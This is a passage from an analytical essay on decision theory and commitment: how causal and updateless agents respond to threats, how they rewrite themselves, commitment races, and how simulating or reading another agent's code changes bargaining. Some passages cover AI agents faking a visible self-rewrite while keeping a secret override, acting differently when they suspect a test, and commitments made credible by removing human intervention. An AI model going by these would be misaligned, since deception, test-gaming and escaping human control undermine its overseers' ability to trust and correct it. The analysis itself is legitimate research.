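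A causal reasoner approves of these steps as long as the threatener has not yet decided. Against a responsive threatener that is 95% accurate, yielding loses 19 on average and refusing loses 5, so a causal reasoner would give up as much as 14 for a binding device. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, a forum post that discusses a similar blackmail case, notes that everyone agrees about this whichever decision theory they prefer.

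### Why a resolution is not enough

An agent that can edit its own program can protect itself without a lock or a contract, by replacing its usual way of weighing threats with an instruction to refuse them. Merely resolving to refuse would not work, as Meacham (2010) explains in *Binding and Its Consequences*. Binding oneself can mean having an extra option that leads straight to the outcome of a plan, with no later chance to reconsider, or having the willpower to stick to a plan while every later choice stays open. Willpower doesn't help an agent that follows CDT, because an agent that carries out an act CDT forbids is no longer following CDT. A causal reasoner that only intends to refuse will therefore give in when the threat arrives, and a good predictor will know this.

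Binding can help even when nobody is trying to exploit the agent. Meacham discusses a case by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (1/2 of the apple, 1/4 and so on) and offers them to Eve in turn. Each piece is worth its size to her, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many. Taking any single piece doesn't affect whether she accepts infinitely many, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would get almost 1.

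Arntzenius and colleagues blame such losses on the agent's inability to bind itself rather than on its decision theory. Meacham disagrees, arguing that an agent that can bind itself faces a different problem, and that doing well in that problem doesn't excuse doing badly in the original one.

### Threat-fulfillers and threat-ignorers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) considered what would happen if people could change their own dispositions. He assumed that they cannot deceive one another and never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. Someone who became a threat-fulfiller, always carrying out threats whatever the consequences, could enslave the rest. They could defend themselves by becoming threat-ignorers, who ignore every threat whatever the consequences. A threat-fulfiller still considers the consequences when deciding whether to make a threat, so he would leave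 a known threat-ignorer alone.

In Parfit's story, two people share a desert island, and one enslaves the other by threatening to blow it up. Killing the master would not help, since the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number. The slave makes himself a threat-ignorer, which frees him. Later the master momentarily forgets about the change and threatens to explode the bomb unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and both die. Parfit concludes that it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it. Under CDT, an agent that rewrote itself to refuse threats was likewise right to do so, but is wrong to refuse when refusing brings on the punishment.

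A useful disposition can also become harmful. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001), a rescue party has just landed, so the man would soon be free if he handed over the coconut. A temporary change of disposition would avoid this problem. Parfit describes a robber who threatens to kill a father's children unless the father opens the safe. In front of the robber, the father takes a drug that makes him briefly insane. The robber sees that threats are now useless and has less reason to stay.

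Parfit remarks that it would be even better to seem to have such a disposition without having it. A causal reasoner would therefore consider faking the rewrite. Suppose it displays a program that refuses but keeps a secret override that lets it pay. A real refuser expects to lose 5 against the 95% accurate threatener. An agent with an undetected override is threatened just as often but pays only 20, so it expects to lose 0.05 × 20 = 1. If the threatener detects the override, the expected loss is 19, as for any agent that yields. If the probability of detection is f, the expected loss from faking is 1 + 18f, which is less than 5 when f is below about 22%. Rivals can work this out too, so they have little reason to trust a rewrite they cannot check thoroughly.

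### Why the date of the rewrite matters

Even a genuine rewrite leaves a gap in the agent's protection. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with an agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The agent can rewrite itself at time 1, someone copies it at time 2, both versions can rewrite themselves at time 3, and they play at time 4.

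At time 1, any change will carry over to the copy. Becoming a cooperator therefore raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 2, so CDT recommends it. If the agent misses this chance, CDT recommends no change at time 3. By then the copy is a separate player that cooperates with some probability p, and the agent expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting. The agent wants the same things at both times, but at time 3 it can no longer cause its copy to cooperate.

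Suppose a causal reasoner rewrites its decision rule on 1 June. A rival that inspects it later will see the new program, so a policy of refusing that rival can prevent a threat. But a rival that read the old program in March and will not look again has already formed its opinion, which the rewrite cannot change. Let a be the probability that this rival will make a committed threat. A successor that refuses it loses 100a on average, and one that yields loses 20a. Yielding is better whenever a is above zero, so CDT recommends a successor that refuses rivals who saw the new program and yields to those who relied on the old one.

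Suppose the agent has four rivals, each of which predicts perfectly and threatens only if it expects to be paid:

| What the rival relies on | Can the June rewrite affect it? | Successor's reply to this rival | Result for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new program, which it reads in September | Yes | Refuses | No threat, so 0 |
| The old program, which it read in March | No | Yields | −20 |
| A copy saved in March, which it reads in September | No | Yields | −20 |
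| A forecast in March that the rewrite is coming, after which it binds itself in April | No | Yields | −20 |

Rewriting its decision rule reduces the agent's total loss from 80 to 60. According to CDT, a successor that refused everyone would lose 300 if the last three rivals all made threats.

The rival with the saved copy shows that the outcome depends on whether the rewrite can influence what a rival sees, rather than on when the rival looks. The rival that forecasts the rewrite knows that the agent will stop paying newcomers on 1 June but will still pay anyone who committed before then, so the coming rewrite gives it a reason to commit in April. Bringing the rewrite forward to February would not help against a rival that had forecast it in January, so both sides have a reason to hurry.

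### Retro blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein call a threat based on an agent's original program "retro blackmail." Their example is a variant of their virus case, in which the share-trading AI system must pay $100 million or the virus will cost it and the researcher $150 million each. In the variant, the researcher has the system's original program, and the system can rewrite itself to refuse before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows this and uses the original program to work out what the system will do.

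A CDT agent reasons that its own choice has no effect on whether the simulated system in the researcher's analysis makes the change. If the simulated system makes the change, the researcher releases no virus, whatever the real system does. If it doesn't, the virus arrives, and a real system that has made itself refuse loses $150 million instead of $100 million. The agent therefore concludes that the change can only do harm. If it assigns probability s to the simulated system leaving itself unchanged, it would pay up to 50s million dollars to avoid being altered. That is $20 million if s is 40%, and $50 million if the agent is certain.

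The opposite argument is that the simulated system runs the same program and faces the same choice, so if the real system decides to change, the simulated one does too, and the researcher never releases the virus. An FDT agent reasons this way and makes the change. Whether it is right to do so depends on how well the rival predicts. A rival that assumed the program would not change would release the virus anyway, and the altered system would lose the full $150 million.

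The causal reasoner may be able to protect itself by showing the researcher its new program before the researcher decides. The rewrite then affects the decision, so CDT recommends adopting a program that refuses. But the researcher has a reason not to look. Schelling noticed that in bargaining by letter, too, a party known to be out of reach has an advantage, because it can't be deterred by a commitment it hasn't heard about.

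In an even simpler case from Meacham, the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the boxes before the agent is born. The agent can never affect the prediction by binding itself, so it takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

### What does a causal reasoner turn into?

Internet forum users call the program that a CDT agent would write to replace itself "Son of CDT". According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, this successor takes one box in Newcomb's problem if the predictor examined the successor itself, but takes both if the predictor examined the original CDT agent and deduced what it would build. Any further agents the successor creates keep the original rewrite as their cut-off date. A comment on the forum post *Can you control the past* likewise concludes that the successor still ignores correlations older than the rewrite.

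These descriptions assume that the agent expects problems like Newcomb's. Wolfgang Spohn recommended in 2011 that people turn themselves into one-boxers even if they have no idea whether they will meet a predictor like Newcomb's. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, objects that this could backfire. In a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only if it finds that the agent would take both boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in this case, so those who would take one box in the ordinary problem get $1,000, and those who would take two get $1,001,000.

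A reader of Schwarz's post replied that situations like Newcomb's problem are common, because people are always judging one another's characters before deciding whom to trust, and that people seldom meet anyone like the demon. This reply is fairly convincing for threats. A threatener has a reason to single out agents that yield, because they pay, whereas the demon gives away a million dollars for no benefit. Still, some rivals might gain by harming agents known to refuse, and a CDT agent would have to estimate how common such rivals are before deciding whether to change its decision rule.

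### Acting on an earlier standpoint

Under what Meacham calls cohesive decision theory, an agent does whatever it would have bound itself to do at the start, judging by its initial beliefs. He suggests that these could be the beliefs it ought to have if it had no evidence. The agent needs neither willpower nor an earlier act of commitment. Its plan can prescribe different acts after different observations, but the rule is updateless, meaning that new evidence doesn't change which plan counts as best.

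An updateless agent has no reason to rewrite itself to refuse mechanical blackmail, because it already acts as the rewritten agent would. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that FDT is similarly stable in fair problems, roughly those in which payoffs depend on how an agent behaves and not on how it is built.

Choosing a whole policy is not enough to stop retro blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an updateless version of CDT still pays, because nothing the agent does could have changed its original program. To refuse, the agent must also treat the researcher's simulation as depending on the same choice, as FDT does.

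An updateless agent also inherits the mistakes of the standpoint it acts from. Suppose it starts out thinking that it lives in one of two possible worlds. In one, a powerful rival takes 400 from any agent whose program shows that it would ever yield. In the other, there is no such rival, only a minor threat that costs 80 more to refuse than to accept. If the powerful rival exists with probability w, a policy of always refusing is better than one of yielding by

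400w − 80(1 − w)

which is positive when w exceeds 1/6. The agent starts with w at 1/2, so it adopts the policy, which it values at 160. It then learns for certain that the powerful rival doesn't exist. A causal reasoner would now yield to the minor threat. The updateless agent refuses and loses the extra 80, for the sake of a world that it knows is not real.

If 1/2 was a sensible estimate, the agent made a good bet and lost. But if a better-informed agent would have started at 5%, the policy was worth 20 − 76 = −56 from the outset, and learning which world is real will never lead the agent to drop it.

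An agent that tries to solve this problem by learning more about its rivals before settling on a standpoint may discover that one of them has already bound itself, and yielding then looks best from its new standpoint. It also cannot learn everything and then disregard whatever weakens its position, because its choice of what to disregard would depend on what it had learned. It is unclear when an agent knows enough to stop learning, since its rivals may become more capable as it does, which makes their reactions harder to foresee. Many rules lie between always updating and never updating, and agents with different histories could settle on different ones.

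Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, propose one such rule for agents that may not have thought of every possibility. When the agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its initial beliefs to include it and reconsiders its plan. For example, an agent that had never thought of the police recovering a ransom would reassess its policy once the idea came up. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) also supports this approach. The rule would not help in the example of the two worlds, because the agent had thought of both and only misjudged how likely they were. It might also encourage threateners to look for new arguments that would make a target reconsider.

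### What a designer can do first

Soares and Fallenstein discuss these cases partly to answer the suggestion that developers could leave an intelligent system to correct its own decision rule. A CDT agent would correct the rule only for the future. It would remain vulnerable to anyone relying on its original program, and might even give up resources to stay that way.

A designer is in a better position because the design comes before every copy of the program. If the designer builds an agent that refuses threats, everyone who later reads its code will see that it refuses, including those who read an archived version of the original. In the example with four rivals, none of them would then make a threat. The designer may also be able to influence a prediction made before the agent exists, which the agent cannot control.

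The designer can also use Schelling's methods. A system that trades shares but has no authority to send money to outsiders cannot pay a blackmailer, and the designer can publish this before anyone makes a threat. The designer can also decide which initial beliefs the system acts on and whether it may revise them. If the designer builds in an unconditional refusal based on a poor estimate of the system's likely rivals, the system will keep acting on that mistake.

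This advantage lasts only until someone else obtains a copy of the system. Suppose developers train a system that yields, someone steals it, and the developers then consider changing it to refuse everyone. If the thief will rely only on the stolen version, developers who follow CDT face the same choice as the agent on 1 June, and they too would have the system refuse everyone except the thief. They also cannot influence a rival that committed itself before the project began, based on a forecast of what they would build.

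## What do rivals gain by committing early?

A rival that commits early enough leaves a causal reasoner with no better option than to yield. The game of Chicken gives a rough idea of what this is worth. A driver who throws out the steering wheel gets a payoff of 1 if the other driver is sure to see this and swerve. In the equilibrium where both drivers choose at random, each gets −0.1 on average. Compared with that equilibrium, committing first gains the driver 1.1.

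The driver may not know whether the rival has already done the same. Suppose the rival has committed unseen with probability u, and that an uncommitted rival will swerve even if the driver does not commit. Then:

EU(commit) = (1 − u) × 1 + u × (−10) = 1 − 11u

EU(swerve) = (1 − u) × 0 + u × (−1) = −u

Committing is better than swerving only when u is below 10%. If each driver puts u at 5%, each expects 0.45 from committing and −0.05 from swerving, so both commit and crash.

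Speed matters because a commitment that the rival sees in time can stop the rival from committing. Let v be the probability that the rival sees the driver's wheel go before making its own decision, in which case it swerves. Otherwise it commits with probability u, as before. Committing is now worth 1 − 11u(1 − v), and it beats swerving when

u × (10 − 11v) < 1

If v is 50%, the driver should commit unless u, the chance that the rival commits otherwise, is above 22%. If v is above 9/11, or about 82%, committing is better whatever u is. Acting sooner raises v, so each driver has a reason to act before the other.

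### Letters that cross in the post

Schelling's bargainers who vow by letter face the same problem. A vow binds its writer when signed, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Schelling points out that each writer must therefore consider the chance that the other has already signed, or will sign before the letter gets there.

In the house sale, suppose the two would settle at 17,500 dollars if neither made a vow. The buyer, who values the house at 20,000, would gain 2,500. A vow to pay no more than 16,000 would raise this to 4,000, unless the seller has also vowed to take no less than 19,000, in which case there is no sale. A buyer who waits can still accept 19,000 and gain 1,000. If the seller has signed with probability u, signing is better when

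4,000(1 − u) > 1,000u + 2,500(1 − u)

which holds for any u below 60%. The limit is much higher than in Chicken because a lost sale costs the buyer only 1,000 more than giving in, while a crash costs a driver 9 times what the driver could gain by winning.

A bargainer who doesn't understand the other side's vows can also have an advantage. If both sides know about this ignorance, the other side knows that only its own restraint can prevent a stalemate.

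### Models of simultaneous commitment

Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of this problem in 1982. *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta, 2011) presents a simplified version. Two bargainers state their demands at the same time, before they know what it would cost them to back down. Each then privately learns its own cost. With probability q the cost exceeds the whole sum, so the bargainer won't back down. Otherwise backing down is free. If the demands are incompatible, each can stick to its own or accept the other's offer. If both accept, they split what is left over equally.

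Suppose the sum is 10 dollars, q is 30%, and one bargainer asks for 5. The other could also ask for 5 and get it. If it asks for 7 instead, there are two possibilities:

- It is stuck (30%). It gets 7 if the first bargainer is free to back down and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4.90.
- It is free to back down (70%). It accepts the offer of 5, and gets 6 if the first bargainer backs down too, for an average of 5.70.

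Overall it expects 5.46, so an equal split is not an equilibrium. But this gamble leaves both stuck 9% of the time, and then they lose everything. Dutta shows that this version always has an equilibrium with a q² chance of breakdown, and that when q is below one half, every equilibrium carries some risk of breakdown.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, assume instead that bargainers can buy an irrevocable commitment for a small fee. They find two equilibria in which one side takes everything, and a symmetric one in which the talks usually fail. In a simplified example, each side can either claim all 10 dollars, for a fee of 10 cents, or stay flexible, and two flexible sides split the money equally. If the other side claims everything with probability p, claiming is worth 10(1 − p) − 0.10 and staying flexible is worth 5(1 − p). These are equal when p is 98%, so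 both sides claim everything, and the talks fail, about 96% of the time.

In a version published in 2008, commitments sometimes fail. One might expect this to make conflict rarer, but it removes the equilibria in which one side gives way. In the only outcome that survives, both sides try to claim everything, and they collide whenever both attempts succeed. Leaving the fee aside, the same example gives these averages against a rival who claims everything:

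| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Payoff from staying flexible | Payoff from also claiming everything | Chance of breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.50 | 3.75 | 25% |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.95 | 81% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 0.10 | 98% |

Each side always does better by claiming than by staying flexible, yet both would get 5 if neither could commit. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, Miettinen and Perea (2010) explain that an aggressive commitment leaves the other side so little that a counterclaim is worth trying even if there is only a small chance that the commitment will fail.

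These results depend on what the models assume about backing down. Dutta objects that Ellingsen and Miettinen fix the chance of success in advance, whatever a bargainer demands. In Dutta's own model, the costs of backing down can take any value in a range, and both sides learn them, with slight errors, before deciding whether to concede. A larger demand then makes it harder for the other side to concede, which lowers the chance that the demand succeeds. If both sides face the same uncertain cost, this effect is enough to prevent breakdown.

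Miettinen and Perea also find immediate agreement when commitments last for only one round and everyone knows whose turn it is to propose. The proposer has no reason to pay for a commitment, so the other side commits to the largest share the proposer will accept.

People do better than the more pessimistic models predict. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs divide 12 euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. A selfish responder who could commit beforehand should have demanded 10, but responders mostly demanded about half. When both sides could commit simultaneously, both tended to choose half, and almost no deals failed in the later rounds, whereas responders in the ordinary ultimatum game were still rejecting offers. The players shared an obvious idea of a fair split, which bargainers with very different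 values or histories might not have.

### Commitment races

In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that agents who choose only by consequences, ignoring how their present options came about, can get caught in "commitment races", in which each hurries to bind itself before it learns that the other has done so. Agents that follow CDT choose this way. Unless reputation matters enough, they both make threats and give in to them, so they have reason to enter the race and to fear losing it.

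The outcome of such a race depends on the order in which agents learn about each other, which can differ from the order in which they commit. Suppose A binds itself on Monday and B plans to do so on Friday. If B hears about A's commitment on Wednesday, B yields and never commits. If B avoids all news of A until after Friday, both are committed and neither yields. If A can tell on Monday that B will bind itself on Friday whatever happens, A does best to yield before B has done anything.

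Thinking about a rival before committing is therefore risky, but an agent needs to think to choose a sensible commitment. All the agents would benefit if everyone learned more before committing, yet each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest. They may end up bound by rules they adopted when they knew very little about bargaining.

Committing early can end badly even when the agents aren't greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each decide to punish bullies but define bullying by different theories of fair division. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

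Suppose A and B are dividing 10 units of a resource, and B can use at most 5. The product of their gains is highest at 5 units each. But the most A could gain is 10 and the most B could gain is 5, so the second theory gives A 6.67 and B 3.33. If A has bound itself to fight anyone who offers it less than 6.67, and B to fight anyone who offers it less than 5, their claims add up to 11.67, so they fight, each sincerely regarding the other as the bully.

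*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds two reasons for concern. A commitment by an AI agent may be credible only if no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to hand over control. And in a large network, a few agents could trigger commitments that set off others and do far more damage.

### Is there a way out of the race?

Yudkowsky replied that such races occur only between agents who respond foolishly to a rival that seems committed. Under his rule of accepting unfair offers only some of the time, a rival doesn't gain by making an unfair demand, however early it committed. He also doubts that an agent should win by thinking less than its opponent. But he accepts that there is a structural problem he doesn't know how to solve, and says he was describing properties a solution should have.

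Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory and has worked on the problem on and off since 2009, is less sure that a solution exists. He doesn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's reasoning about one game into a general decision rule. He thinks agents may be unable to do better than race as cleverly as they can, perhaps with some trading.

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) calls the combination of fair demands and occasional acceptance the Fair Policy. It prevents conflict if nearly everyone adopts it, or if rivals adjust their demands to it. DiGiovanni sees no good reason to expect either. A supporter of the policy fears exploitation and so refuses to adjust to a rival's demand, and the rival can refuse to adjust for the same reason.

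Causal reasoners make this worse. If a responder accepts a demand for $6 out of $10 with probability 82%, the proposer expects $4.92 and would rather ask for $5. But if the proposer has to commit without knowing whom it will meet, demanding $6 is more profitable than asking for $5 when more than about 7% of responders accept anything. Responders who follow the Fair Policy will then face unfair demands that others have made profitable, and 18% of those deals will fail.

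DiGiovanni also argues that updatelessness doesn't end the race to commit. An updateless agent can correct a commitment it made because it overlooked a possibility. But if two updateless agents both disregard news of the other's demand to avoid weakening their own positions, they are playing Chicken without responding to each other's moves. Each drives straight if it initially thought the other was likely enough to swerve. Their initial beliefs may be incompatible, so both may drive straight.

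Another of Yudkowsky's proposals would limit the damage. Each side lists outcomes in order, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome is worse for both sides but concedes something to the other side's view. A list might begin (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The two sides settle where their lists meet, which wastes something but avoids a fight. DiGiovanni imagines a hostile AI system that expects a friendly one to back down. Agreeing to the procedure would make a fight less likely, so the friendly system might demand more. The hostile system therefore declines. The friendly system could promise not to raise its demand, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if the hostile system had declined.

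Even so, DiGiovanni expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time. Kokotajlo is also fairly optimistic, partly because aggressive commitments cause damaging fights when many rivals have defences against exploitation. He suggests that an agent could put off thinking about what hostile rivals might commit to until it has found good rules for bargaining.

A reader of DiGiovanni's post asked why people should not leave the matter to future AI systems, which would be better at it. DiGiovanni answered that the first of these systems might have to make these decisions before they were good at making them, and that developers might already have built in a bad policy.

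*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post from April 2025, is more confident about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than any human. It argues that there isn't much time pressure, because an agent can take its time, provided it commits before examining its rival's commitment and before its own reasoning becomes too complex for the rival to check. Since neither side can see the other's commitment when making its own, both should choose demands that are likely to be compatible, and a penalty can keep small mistakes from becoming disasters.

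In the post's example, both sides claim 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, and then a further half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. They end up with 47% each. In general, if both claim c% and follow this rule, each is left with 200 − 3c:

| Both sides claim | Each ends up with | Total destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
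| 55% | 35% | 30% |
| 60% | 20% | 60% |

Three days after defending the argument with 75% confidence, its author found what might be a fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to any rival that committed before it could know about the exception. This would avoid fights with such rivals, and it could not have encouraged them to commit, because they didn't know about it. But if agents adopt the exception, rivals who commit early, without knowing about it, win after all. A commenter replied that rivals would come to expect such exceptions and exploit them, so agents who noticed the pattern would have a reason to refuse. This reply requires an agent to treat its refusal as discouraging decisions that the refusal cannot affect, which a causal reasoner would not accept.

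### What a threatener has to know

All of these incentives depend on how likely the other side is to yield. A threatener doesn't need to know its target's decision theory to predict this, but knowing that the target follows CDT and has not bound itself would be enough. It could learn this from the target's code, a published design, tests or a copy of the target.

Code is most useful if it is readable. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, note that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning usually store their policies as millions of numbers in a neural network, which another agent can't easily interpret. They had language models write policies as ordinary source code and revise them after reading an opponent's code. This worked in several simple coordination games and in a foraging task on a grid. One agent can therefore respond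 in practice to another's actual policy, at least when both are short programs.

A published design is weaker evidence, because the system may not behave as its developers intended or may have changed since publication. Tests can also mislead. A causal reasoner that recognises a test has every reason to refuse the threat, because refusing carries no penalty and may deter real threats later. A threatener would learn more by running a copy that cannot tell the test from a real encounter.

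Even then, the copy may suspect that it is in a test. Suppose it assigns probability m to this and cares only about what happens to the real agent. If it is in a test, refusing prevents a real threat and avoids a loss of 20. If it isn't, refusing loses an extra 80. Under CDT, it refuses when 20m > 80(1 − m), or when m exceeds 80%. If m is 50%, the copy yields, and the threatener learns that the real agent would too.

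*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) mentions further obstacles. The other party might supply fake code, change the code after sharing it, or be unwilling to reveal trade secrets.

### Who benefits when agents can see each other?

In the running example, a committed threat is worth making if more than a third of targets yield. Suppose a threatener can either act on this average or inspect each target perfectly before deciding:

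| Share of targets that yield | Inspection | Who receives threats | Loss to a yielder | Loss to a refuser | Threatener's gain per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | Yes | Yielders | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| 50% | No | Everyone | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| 50% | Yes | Yielders | 20 | 0 | 10 |

When yielders are rare, secrecy protects them because threateners can't tell them from agents that would refuse, and inspection removes that protection. When yielders are common, inspection doesn't hurt them further, and it spares the refusers threats that would have failed and done great damage. The threatener gains from inspection in both cases, so it has a reason to spend resources on it.

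A refuser thus wants others to be able to check its policy, while an agent that yields wants to hide its own. But if refusers can prove their policies and all of them do, a threatener can infer that any agent that hides its policy yields.

Kovařík and colleagues study the value of visibility more generally, using games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. If a subsidy makes the cost of simulation negative, the first player always simulates and then gives its best reply, so the simulated player is in effect committing first. In Chicken, the simulated driver goes straight and the simulator swerves. Visibility removes the equilibrium in which both drivers choose at random and sometimes crash, as well as the one the simulator would have preferred, in which the other driver swerves.

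The ability to see can therefore be a disadvantage, as one of their examples shows:

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, player 2 does best by playing left whatever player 1 does, so player 1 plays down and gets 2. If player 2 knows that player 1 will simulate it, player 2 plays right. Player 1 then does best by playing up, which lowers its payoff from 2 to 1 and raises player 2's from 1 to 2.

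The simulated player's advantage depends on the assumption that the simulator always gives its best reply and never carries out a threat that would hurt it. A committed threatener does not behave this way. It inspects the target and binds itself before the target replies, so the target moves first only if it has already fixed its policy. A causal reasoner that waits for the threat before deciding gains nothing from being inspected, and shows the threatener that it will give in.

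Both players gain from visibility when their only problem is a lack of trust. In another example, Alice has 100,000 dollars in savings and is considering letting a company's AI system manage the money. If the company is honest, each side makes 25,000. If it cheats, it takes the savings and the profit, 150,000 in all. Without simulation, Alice expects the company to cheat and keeps her money in the bank. If she can check the system by simulating it, at a cost of 7,000, there is an equilibrium in which she checks five times out of six and the company cheats 7% of the time. Alice then gains 16,250 on average and the company 25,000. The company therefore benefits if others can check its system, and *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) notes that an owner in this position might make the system easier to understand or help pay for the check.

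Two causal reasoners who can see each other's code can also cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. DiGiovanni describes a program that cooperates if the other player's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both submit it, neither gains by submitting something else. The method works because both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but it doesn't determine which of several acceptable deals two bargainers should choose.

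In other cases, visibility hurts everyone. Kovařík and colleagues imagine a joint business that would earn two partners 100 each. One partner would keep the profit in a password-protected account. If the other can learn the password by simulating the first, the first expects theft and refuses to start the business, so both get nothing.

When rivals make threats or incompatible demands, the benefit of seeing each other's commitments depends on when they see them. If each driver in Chicken is certain to see the other throw out the steering wheel in time to react, they never crash. But this certainty also makes committing early more valuable, so both drivers have a stronger reason to hurry. If they see each other's commitments only after both have committed, it is too late to prevent the crash.

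A driver who wants to win may also refuse to look at whether the other driver has committed. Visible commitments prevent collisions only if neither driver can avoid seeing them, or if each has more to lose from a crash than they hope to gain by staying ignorant.

Bargainers may be less willing to commit when the other side cannot easily see their commitments. Massey (2014), in a thesis on bargaining, notes that if the other side cannot tell a real commitment from a bluff, a bargainer may as well bluff and stay flexible. Schelling points out that two sides who both fear a stalemate may agree to negotiate in secret, so that neither can stake its reputation on a demand.

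## What does refusal cost when the threatener was never responsive?

An unconditional committer binds itself to a threat or demand whatever it expects the target to do, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws out the steering wheel without looking at the other car. A policy of refusing deters only rivals who would hold back if they expected refusal. An unconditional committer makes its threat anyway, and the refuser suffers the punishment.

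### The break-even share

Suppose a target meets a series of rivals with the stakes of the running example. A share u of them are unconditional committers, and the rest are responsive threateners who predict perfectly. A target that yields receives a threat from every rival and pays 20 each time. A target that refuses receives threats only from the unconditional committers, and loses 100 to each. The average costs per rival are:

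Cost of yielding = 20

Cost of refusing = 100u

Refusing is better when u is below 0.2. If 10% of rivals are unconditional, refusing costs 10 on average, and if 30% are, it costs 30. For a demand d and damage h, the limit is d/h:

| Demand | Damage | Refusing is better if the unconditional share is below |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 90% |
| 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 20 | 100 | 20% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

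As with imperfect predictors, greedy threats are easier to refuse than modest ones.

Prediction errors lower the limit because responsive rivals then threaten some refusers by mistake. In the running example, the limit falls from 20% to about 15% if the rivals' predictions are right 95% of the time, and to about 9% if they are right 90% of the time.

A refuser can't estimate u from the threats it receives. Suppose it meets 100 rivals, 5 of whom make threats unconditionally. It receives five threats and loses 500, but it would have lost 2,000 with a policy of yielding. Its records contain five losses and no successes, because the 95 rivals who stayed away never made a threat for it to record.

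A refuser that receives a threat can infer that the sender threatens unconditionally, because a perfect predictor would have foreseen the refusal and not sent the threat. To benefit from refusing, it has to ignore this inference and use the value u had before the threat arrived, as an updateless agent does.

### Who does not respond?

A reckless threatener doesn't consider that punishing a refusal will leave it 10 worse off. A mistaken one considers this but relies on old or false information about the target. Some automated systems form no expectations at all. For example, a program might send the same demand to every address on a list and destroy the files of anyone who hasn't paid within a week.

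Other agents are unresponsive because someone arranged it. A commenter on Mikhail Samin's forum post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* gives the everyday example of customer service, where a company can have staff present an offer they have no authority to discuss and judge them by how many customers they send away with nothing.

A rival may threaten a target even when it knows the target will refuse. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025), another forum post, starts from Yudkowsky's argument that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock. His example is a prisoner's dilemma with a third option, "nuke", which lowers both players' payoffs by 100. A player can gain by threatening to nuke an opponent that gives in to threats, but the threat is pointless against a rock that always defects. He concludes that an agent shouldn't build in the ability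 to give in. The post replies that a threatener with other victims might nuke the rock anyway, to show them that acting like a rock won't protect them.

The running example shows when punishing refusers would be profitable. Suppose a threatener has 100 targets, of which 90 yield and 10 refuse. It collects 1,800 and spends 100 on punishing the refusers. If sparing them would lead six of the others to stop paying, it would save 100 and lose 120, so it punishes. But this depends on how the audience reacts. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions that members of the mafia may gain respect by carrying out threats, but says that in most cases the signal this sends probably does the threatener more harm than good.

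### Is unresponsiveness itself a strategy?

Samin advises a target to treat a stone with "Threat" written on it like any other threatener, even if the stone's behaviour doesn't seem to depend on the reply. A reader objected that a driver would surely swerve to avoid a boulder rolling down a hill, or an animal too simple to model anyone's reasoning. If drivers do swerve in these cases, other agents have an incentive to appear just as unresponsive.

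For Samin, the answer depends on why the boulder is there. A target should swerve to avoid a natural boulder, but should refuse if someone became a boulder, or made one, because they expected others to swerve. Yudkowsky's Arbital page *Ultimatum Game* makes the same distinction. A farmer shouldn't reject a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain. But suppose a proposer has 10 dollars to divide with a robot programmed to reject anything under 9. If the proposer believes that someone designed the robot, it should apply Yudkowsky's randomising rule and offer 9 at most 55% of the time.

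On this view, the target's real opponent is the threatener's maker. One reply to *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* describes refusal as punishment for the earlier decision to be unfair, even if the target now faces only a literal rock. Makers could try to hide where their rocks came from, but the reply argues that this would stop working if it became common, because targets would begin to suspect every rock.

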